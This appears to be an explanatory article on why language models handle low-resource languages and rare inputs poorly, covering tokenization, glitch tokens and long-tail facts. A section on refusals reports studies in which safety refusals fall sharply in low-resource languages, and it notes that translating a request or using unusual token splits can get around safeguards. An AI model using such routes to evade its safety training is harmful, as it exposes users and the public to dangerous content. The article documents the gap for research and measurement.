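# Low-resource languages and rare inputs: why language models fail on them and why their safeguards weaken

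## Rare inputs, low-resource languages and how a language model is built

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers gather a very large corpus of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the network until it predicts each next piece well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model's abilities depend on what its corpus contains and how often, and the corpus is very uneven. About two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, are in English, while most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages barely appear.

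A rare input is a request that resembles little of the training text, because of its language, subject or wording. A model may fail on such a request by giving a wrong or incoherent answer, or by answering a harmful one that it would have refused in ordinary English.

### The long tail

The unevenness is easiest to see inside a single language. Count every word in a large text, rank the words from most to least common, and the number of times a word occurs turns out to be roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

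f(r) ≈ C / r

Here r is a word's rank, f(r) is how often it occurs, and C is the count of the most common word. The second word on the list occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s, though Estoup had published the same finding in 1916. The pattern appears in almost all natural languages, according to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), but nobody has yet derived it rigorously.

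In a text of one million words that follows the law exactly and uses 50,000 different words, the most common word occurs about 88,000 times, the hundredth about 880 times, the ten-thousandth about nine times and the last about twice. The 100 most common words make up about 45% of the text, while the 40,000 rarest, which are four fifths of the vocabulary, make up only 14%. In real text, the rarest words are often even rarer. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from the 1960s, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times, and about half of the 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once.

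Zipf's law is an approximation. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books, and the most successful version passed a statistical test for just over 40% of the books. For a language model, the general shape matters more than the exact curve. A few items occur constantly, and a very large number, called the long tail, occur a handful of times each.

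A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often pieces of words. In the experiments in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a model learned frequent tokens early in training and rare ones substantially later. When training stops, a model is therefore most likely to have learned badly, or not at all, whatever is rarest in its training data.

The distribution of languages in web text also has a long tail, and it is even more concentrated at the top than the distribution of words. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and Russian, the next largest language in its comparison, for 6.5%. Under an exact Zipf curve, the second language would have about 21%.

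### Kinds of rarity and kinds of failure

A request can be rare because of its language, a term or fact it involves, or the way it is written. A simple question about the weather is a rare input if the user writes it in Fijian. A question in plain English about the harbour rules of a small fishing port uses familiar words, but perhaps only one page on the web has the answer. Dialect spelling, professional shorthand and code-switching (mixing two or more languages in one text) can make a request rare even when its language and subject are common. These kinds of rarity often occur together, as when someone in Lagos asks about a local plant remedy in a mixture of Yoruba and English. The distinction still helps because adding more Yoruba text to a corpus does little to help a model answer a question about a fact that nobody has written down.

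The effect of rarity on answer quality is clearest for languages. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models on 30 languages. Each model translated English sentences into a language and back, and a panel of other models judged how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold drop in share lowered quality by about the same amount. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Models did much worse on low-resource languages, though the gap has been shrinking with successive releases.

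Fluent output can hide this kind of failure, so a user who judges a model's command of a language by how smoothly it writes will probably overrate it. In a second task, Burkert and colleagues asked models whether single sentences contained a grammatical error. One sample sentence has the wrong case ending on the Finnish for "to Thailand", and three of five models accepted it. The best model in the whole test scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked the sentences because they fooled several models, so the score describes hard cases and not everyday text.

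The other failure is that models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests translated into 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of requests in languages with a lot of data, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little data. In the last group, the rate ranged from 28.8% to 70.3% across the three models. All three are small open models from 2024, so the results are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is in current systems.

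A model needs a fair command of a language to answer requests well in it, including harmful ones. If its ability in the language improves without better safety training, it can therefore begin to give dangerous answers to requests it previously answered uselessly.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or few language tools, however many people speak it. Researchers have defined the term more precisely in several ways. The most widely used scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. It measures labelled data, which people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large research catalogues, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages.

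| Class | Data available in 2020 | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Navajo | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Much web text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
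| 4 | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Very much of both | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 5 contains seven languages and class 0 contains 2,191. Because Joshi and colleagues counted datasets without measuring their size, languages in the same class can have very different amounts of training text. Swahili and Yoruba are both in class 2, but *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that continued the training of existing models on African languages, had 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and only 0.26 billion of Yoruba.

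The second common measure is a language's share of Common Crawl. Most developers do not publish the mixture of languages in their training data, so researchers use the web as a stand-in. Aziz and colleagues sort languages by share into three resource tiers: high-resource (above 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) and low-resource (below 0.1%). The table applies those limits to the shares that Burkert and colleagues took from a March 2026 crawl.

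| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | high |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | high |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | medium |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | medium |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | low |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | low |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | low |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Common Crawl runs a language detector over HTML pages only and counts each page under its main language. The detector can identify 160 languages, so thousands of others have no share of their own. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

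The schemes do not always agree. Indonesian is high-resource by its web share of 1.10%, but Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3 because it lacks labelled data. Korean has a smaller web share but is one class higher. *M-GATE* puts both Korean and Arabic in its top tier, on the grounds that every major laboratory trains and tests its models specifically on them. The term "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different languages in different studies. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers that use the term, found no settled meaning. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data. Others were missing software, a shortage of trained linguists, poor access to computers and the absence of a language from schools and government.

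The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well resourced a language is. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) notes that Yoruba, with about 47 million native speakers, is in class 2, while Belarusian, with 5.1 million, is in class 3. Tajik has 8.4 million speakers, more than Belarusian, but is in class 1. Korean and Tagalog have about the same number of speakers, but the web has 84 times as many pages in Korean. Even Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has nearly four times Tagalog's share of the web, because people in the Philippines write much of their web content in English. Large languages outside the lowest tier are also underrepresented. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but 5.6% of Common Crawl pages, and Arabic has 4.1% of speakers but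 0.7% of pages. Datasets prepared for training are even more skewed. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the volume and Arabic ones 0.2%.

### The stages a request meets

Between a user's question and the reply lie several components, and rare text can cause trouble in any of them.

The tokenizer splits the request into tokens and replaces each with a number. It usually needs more tokens for a word from a language that was rare in its training data. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, gives the model the knowledge of languages and facts it uses to predict an answer. Safety training then adjusts the same network, with far fewer examples, so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Filters, often separate classifiers called guard models, check the request or the finished answer and block what they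 classify as harmful.

Each component learns from data with a different mixture of languages. A language can have enough text in pretraining for the model to answer questions in it and still be almost absent from safety training. Researchers use the term mismatched generalization for cases where the model's abilities extend to an input but its safety training does not. Developers' priorities add to the effect, because laboratories give dedicated later training to languages such as Korean and Arabic. Burkert and colleagues placed Czech and Indonesian a tier lower because they lack this training, although both have a larger share of the web than Korean and Arabic.

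### Refusals and how to count them

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as declining to explain how to kill weeds because the request contains the word "kill". Both rates matter because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the over-refusal rate from the refusal rate for harmful requests. In low-resource languages, their models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a difference of about 34 percentage points. The low over-refusal rate also shows that the models were still answering requests in these languages, and they answered many of the harmful ones too.

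A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some people translate a request to get around a safeguard, but a person who writes in Tajik because it is their mother tongue encounters the same weakness without trying to.

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers / harmful requests tried

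If a model receives 200 harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to 50, the rate is 25%. Some studies instead report the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. Ivanova measured compliance on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, and found rates of 4.9% in English and between 24.7% and 92% in four lower-resource languages.

The two rates measure different things. In Belarusian, the same model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but its attack success rate was 16%. In the other cases, about 8% of requests, it neither refused nor gave harmful content. A model that knows a language poorly may misread the question, answer off topic or produce garbled text, and a compliance rate counts all such answers as safety failures. An attack success rate excludes them, so it can make a model look safe in a language when the model just can't write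 it well enough to give a harmful answer.

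## How rare text is split into tokens

The tokenizer can only use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from a sample of text before pretraining. Strings that are common in the sample get their own tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare strings into several shorter tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage described in 1994 as a way to compress data. The version for language models works as follows:

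1. Split the sample text into its smallest units.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs.
3. Join the most common pair into a new unit, add it to the vocabulary and record the merge.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "rain" ten times, "train" six times, "rainy" four times, "tin" three times and "rat" twice. At the start every letter is a separate unit. The pair "i" and "n" occurs in every word except "rat", which makes 23 times, more than any other pair. The first four merges are:

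| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 23 | in |
| 2 | r + a | 22 | ra |
| 3 | ra + in | 20 | rain |
| 4 | t + rain | 6 | train |

To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single letters again and applies the recorded merges in the same order. All four merges apply to "train", which becomes one token. Only the second merge applies to "tyrant", which never occurred in the sample, so it becomes five tokens: "t", "y", "ra", "n" and "t".

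Tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, each with 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese character takes three. Because all text is stored as bytes, a tokenizer can represent any script, even one absent from its training data, but it may need many tokens to do so. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why", which the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits into six tokens.

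### Fertility

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word:

fertility = tokens / words

English has a fertility of about 1.2 tokens per word on most recent tokenizers, so the typical English word is a single token. To compare languages fairly, researchers use parallel texts, which contain the same sentences translated into many languages. Petrov and colleagues took 2,000 sentences in 200 languages and divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the same text needed about 1.5 times as many tokens in Portuguese as in English, 3 times as many in Arabic, 11.7 times as many in Burmese and 15 times as many in Shan, a language of Myanmar.

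Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies and do better on average, but the gains are uneven. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured 19 African languages on 11 tokenizers and found higher fertility than English in every case. The table gives some of the results as multiples of English fertility. The last column shows how many words fit into a 128,000-token context window (the text a model can take in at once) with GPT-5's tokenizer. N'Ko is a West African script.

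| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Words in the window, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 77,821 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 56,680 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 | 14,272 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.73 | 11,781 |

Amharic shares a script with Tigrinya, and its fertility depends mostly on whether developers give that script enough of the vocabulary. Google did so in Gemma 4. Meta made a similar improvement between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, when it enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on far more multilingual text. The average multiple for Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.26 to 3.24. None of the three tokenizers in the table improved much on N'Ko.

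These multiples compare tokens per word, which is not quite the measure Petrov and colleagues used. One word in Amharic or Zulu often expresses what takes several in English, so the ratio overstates how many extra tokens the same sentence needs in those languages.

### What the extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so a language with high fertility costs more to use. Somide priced a service on GPT-5 that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. It would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is probably too high for equal content, because the calculation assumes 1,000 words in every language. The same Amharic service would cost about $49,500 a year on Gemma 4, which uses about a third as many tokens and has a lower price per token.

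A model also writes its answer one token at a time, so users whose language is split into more tokens wait longer for a reply of the same length. Their long conversations and documents also fill the context window sooner, and the application then has to drop part of them.

Estimates of training costs are less reliable. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues calculate in *The Token Tax* (2025) that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost, because the attention mechanism compares each token with the others and its computation grows with the square of the text's length. But computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the length, and developers normally train on fixed-size windows of text, so doubling the tokens should cost closer to twice as much.

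### A ceiling that more data cannot lift

High fertility can persist even when developers add more of a language to the tokenizer's sample, so a shortage of data does not always explain it. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) raised Nepali's share of the sample, and fertility stayed near 4.4 tokens per word.

The cause was a rule that cuts text into chunks, normally words, before any merging. Merges can't cross from one chunk into the next, which prevents tokens such as "the cat". The rule in GPT-2, which many later tokenizers copied, defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. But in the script used for Nepali and Hindi, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard classes those signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts a Nepali word at every vowel sign. The word for "Nepali" has six characters, three of them marks, so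 it is split into six pieces.

A text has at least as many tokens as chunks, whatever the vocabulary. The GPT-2 rule splits the Nepali test text into 4.67 chunks per word, so its fertility can't fall below 4.67. When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, fertility changed by only 1.7%. After they changed the rule to accept marks, the same increase changed fertility by 33.9%. With half the training text in Nepali, the new rule lowered Nepali fertility from 4.78 to 1.58. English fertility rose by 2.1% because Nepali words took up some of the vocabulary.

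OpenAI had already corrected the rule in GPT-4o, which uses 2.32 tokens per Nepali word, compared with 6.98 for GPT-4. But among 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63.3% still had a letters-only rule. DeepSeek-V3 has a correct rule but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Devanagari text in its training data.

### Does bad tokenization lower accuracy?

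The evidence linking high fertility (more tokens per word) to wrong answers is mixed. Lundin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages. For each of ten models, they fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility in each subject. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 cases, but only 12 slopes were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

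However, languages with little training text also tend to have high fertility, and Lundin and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between fertility and GPT-4o's scores in 15 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof, which needs only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but 59% in Amharic, which needs more than seven times as many. Somide's explanation is that Amharic is fairly well represented in training data and Wolof is not. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because none of the five GPT-4o slopes in *The Token Tax* remained significant after the correction either.

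Controlled experiments are more informative because they can change only the tokenizer. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models had the same architecture, training corpus and token budget. They were scored in bits per byte, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer altered the score by more than chance differences between training runs did. The effect tended to be larger in languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the text used to train the tokenizer made predictions in that language worse every time.

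Regmi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. In small models with 268 million parameters, their corrected rule lowered bits per byte in Nepali by 4.43% for the same amount of computation.

A badly fitting tokenizer makes a model worse at predicting a language, but this does not show that it causes many of the wrong answers people get from current systems. The models of Meister and colleagues had 1.27 billion parameters and scored too close to chance on several ordinary benchmarks to reveal a difference. Part of the apparent benefit of low fertility also came from the set-up, because with a fixed number of training tokens, a model trains on more text if its tokenizer uses fewer tokens per word. After adjusting for this, they found a significant link between compact tokenization and better prediction in only one of four estimates. The contrast between Wolof and Amharic suggests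 that the amount of training text matters more than the tokenizer.

Giving rare languages a larger part of the vocabulary can make a model worse at predicting them. In one experiment, Meister and colleagues reversed the usual proportions, giving the languages with the least training text the largest shares of the sample used to train the tokenizer. Tamil had the largest share, and its prediction error rose the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. The rise was about half as large when the model never read the same document twice. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the additional tokens meant.

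### Under-trained tokens

A model represents each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. These numbers start with arbitrary values, and training adjusts a token's input vector when that token occurs in the text. If the token almost never occurs, its vector stays close to its starting values or, if training uses weight decay, shrinks towards zero. Such a token is called an under-trained token or glitch token. The tokenizer can still produce it, but the model hasn't learned a reliable meaning for it.

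Such tokens can arise from the merging procedure. In the example above, "ra" entered the vocabulary because the pair occurred 22 times. Once "rain" had its own token, "ra" was used only in the two occurrences of "rat". More often, such tokens arise because developers train the tokenizer on one body of text and the model on another, so a string that was frequent in the first may be missing from the second.

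The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Cooper (then publishing as Rumbelow) and Watkins described a set of tokens that caused previously undocumented failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of the models responded with insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token and so repeat itself exactly.

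Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search for such tokens into a largely automatic procedure. They first removed tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text. In most models they then looked for input vectors with a very small length. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measured how far each other token's vector points away from that average:

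distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e is the token's vector and u is the average vector for unused tokens. A distance near 0 means the two point the same way, so the token has probably had little training. Finally, the researchers prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check the method directly on that model, and the suspicious vectors belonged to tokens that rarely occurred in training.

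| Model | Where its tokenizer came from | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the model's own corpus | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from GPT-4's | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from GPT-4's | 151,646 | 2,450 |

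Typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo, which was trained on a different corpus, has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. This is good evidence that the training corpus affects which tokens end up under-trained. The username " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-2.

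A single unusual document can be enough to add a token to a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file of solutions to a word game. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), many of the tokens in StarCoder2 come from variable names, while most of those in two other programming models with larger vocabularies are non-Latin words or characters. A model with a large multilingual vocabulary can therefore have many tokens for a script without having learned to use them.

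Later models still mishandle some tokens. The vocabulary of GPT-4o includes Chinese phrases from spam, such as the name of a lottery app. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 did about 50% worse at explaining or repeating such tokens than normal Chinese ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older vocabulary without these phrases, repeated them perfectly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) identifies a well-known Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, using only the model's weights.

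Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in ten models and classed 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B as glitch tokens. They counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its number of characters. This is a broad test, because a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters. By this test, 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B fails, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.43% for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The higher figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown tenfold since 2024.

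The errors can be hard to notice. In one example, a model answered a question about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, by describing a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space after "fort", the model described the library correctly. Researchers have also found that unusual token splits can weaken a model's refusals.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token causes new errors. When Tang and colleagues removed "rastructure" from Qwen3.8-27B this way, they also broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose to 12.74%. Their repair leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. It searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and substitutes it whenever the glitch token comes up. Across the ten models, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal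 ones. The repair can't supply knowledge the model never acquired, so it helps little with a language that was almost absent from pretraining.

### Models without a tokenizer

A more radical remedy is to drop the vocabulary and process bytes or characters directly. Google's ByT5 takes UTF-8 bytes as input, and its CANINE takes Unicode characters. Neither model relies on a sample of text to determine which strings become tokens, so neither can end up with a vocabulary full of obscure usernames.

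Petrov and colleagues found that models that read bytes or characters reduce the disparity between languages but don't eliminate it, although *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) describes them as eliminating it. With ByT5, which reads bytes, the same text is 3.9 times as long in Shan as in English, compared with 15 times with GPT-4's tokenizer. Shan letters and vowel signs take three bytes each, while English letters take one. CANINE lowers the ratio for Shan to 1.4 because it counts each character once. A disparity remains, since Chinese needs only about a third as many characters as English.

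Byte models need much longer inputs. In the test sentences of Regmi and colleagues, each GPT-4 token covers about 4.9 bytes of English, so a passage of 100 English tokens would be about 490 bytes long. The same passage in Shan takes about 1,500 GPT-4 tokens and would take about 1,930 bytes. Switching to bytes would reduce the ratio of Shan to English length from about 15 to about 4, but mainly by making the English input longer, and the Shan input would also be longer than before.

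Developers can recover some of the lost speed by processing bytes in groups or spending less computation on some of them. Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that few developers had adopted these designs. Two years later, all 11 tokenizers in Somide's main comparison still used a vocabulary of word pieces.

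## How often something must appear before a model learns it

A model can process a question without difficulty and still be unable to answer it. Whether it can recall a fact depends heavily on how many training documents state it. The clearest early measurements of this effect, from 2022, used open models with public training data.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took thousands of trivia questions and counted the relevant documents for each in the models' training data. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the full answer and another 27% contained some useful information. Even with this rough criterion, accuracy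 clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

People who were given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

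Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B. More web text seemed unlikely to help much either, because mostly the same facts were rare in all five corpora the study examined (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

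Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, concluded that scaling mostly improves recall of popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that it helps considerably with rare ones. Mallen and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often the web mentions it. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Both groups expected models of any practical size to remain unreliable on rare facts.

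### Little-known facts about well-known subjects

Facts about a popular subject can be obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted how accurately the model answered.

People write more about what a drug treats (its indications) than about who must not take it (its contraindications). *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) sampled three facts of each kind for 574 drugs. The drugs' Wikipedia articles mentioned 20.3% of the indications but only 9.8% of the contraindications. Both kinds of fact concern the same drugs, so differences in how well known the drugs are can't explain the gap.

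The researchers then gave five versions of Qwen2.5 multiple-choice questions with five options. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest version to 49.8% for the largest, which has 28 times as many parameters. On contraindications, every version scored between 22% and 27%, and guessing would give 20%.

Rayeed and colleagues attribute the failures to missing text. Contraindications are not obscure in themselves, since the official labels that US regulations require name them about as often as indications. But missing text probably explains only part of the failures. Among facts that Wikipedia does name, the largest model had learned 84.2% of the indications and only 40.0% of the contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. If so, where a fact appears matters as well as how often.

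### Rare facts in newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, distinguishing between facts a model has stored and facts it can recall when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to supply the rest. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the fact in Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at that club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model usually got all four questions right.

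The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. In the last row, the model could reason, meaning it wrote out intermediate text before answering.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

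Multiplying the rows shows that the model both stored and recalled about 60% of the rare facts without reasoning and about 79% with it. For popular facts, the figures are about 84% and 95%. Newer models therefore seem to do far better on rare facts than GPT-3 did, though the two tests use different questions.

Reasoning helps even with a question that takes only one step. Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not stored.

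The storage test was easier than the recall test because the model had about 100 words of context and needed to pass only one of two versions. Some of the difference between storage and recall therefore comes from how they were defined. The different definitions don't explain the difference between popular and rare facts, since both had to meet the same criteria.

A more serious limitation is that every fact came from Wikipedia, so the study doesn't show whether models have learned facts that appear on only one web page. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly agree on common factual questions, and it looks for harder ones in text that filters would normally remove from training data. Larger models also still store more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of Wikipedia facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27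 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses recall of obscure facts to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has never read them can only guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a minimum error rate on such facts for base models, which have been through pretraining only. Their argument builds on the Good-Turing estimate, a method by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953.

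Suppose a corpus contains N statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything people write. How likely is it that the next statement will be about somebody new? To estimate this, remove one statement at random and check whether the others mention the same person. They don't if that person appeared exactly once. The chance that a statement is new compared with all the others is therefore the share of statements about people who appear once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate:

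chance that the next person is new ≈ people who appear exactly once / N

The algebra gives the same result. If pᵢ is the probability that a statement is about person i, the expected singleton rate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all people. The expected probability of drawing a new person is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Corresponding terms differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for rarely mentioned people. Famous people contribute almost nothing to either sum because they are nearly certain to be in the corpus already.

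Pretraining makes a base model imitate its corpus, so it will state birthdays for people it has never read about roughly as often as new people would turn up in further text. Nearly all of those dates will be wrong, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The error rate should therefore be at least about as high as the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%:

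error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's pattern of answering differs from that of its training text.

If a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum is about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the result is negative, so the formula gives no minimum.

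A model could memorise all 20 million birthdays that it has seen once and still make the errors the theorem predicts, because those errors concern people it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound and described an algorithm that memorises every training fact and guesses the rest. The algorithm's error rate is close to the minimum, so the bound cannot be much higher. Real models make further errors because they also fail to learn facts that they have seen several times, as BLOOM-176B did.

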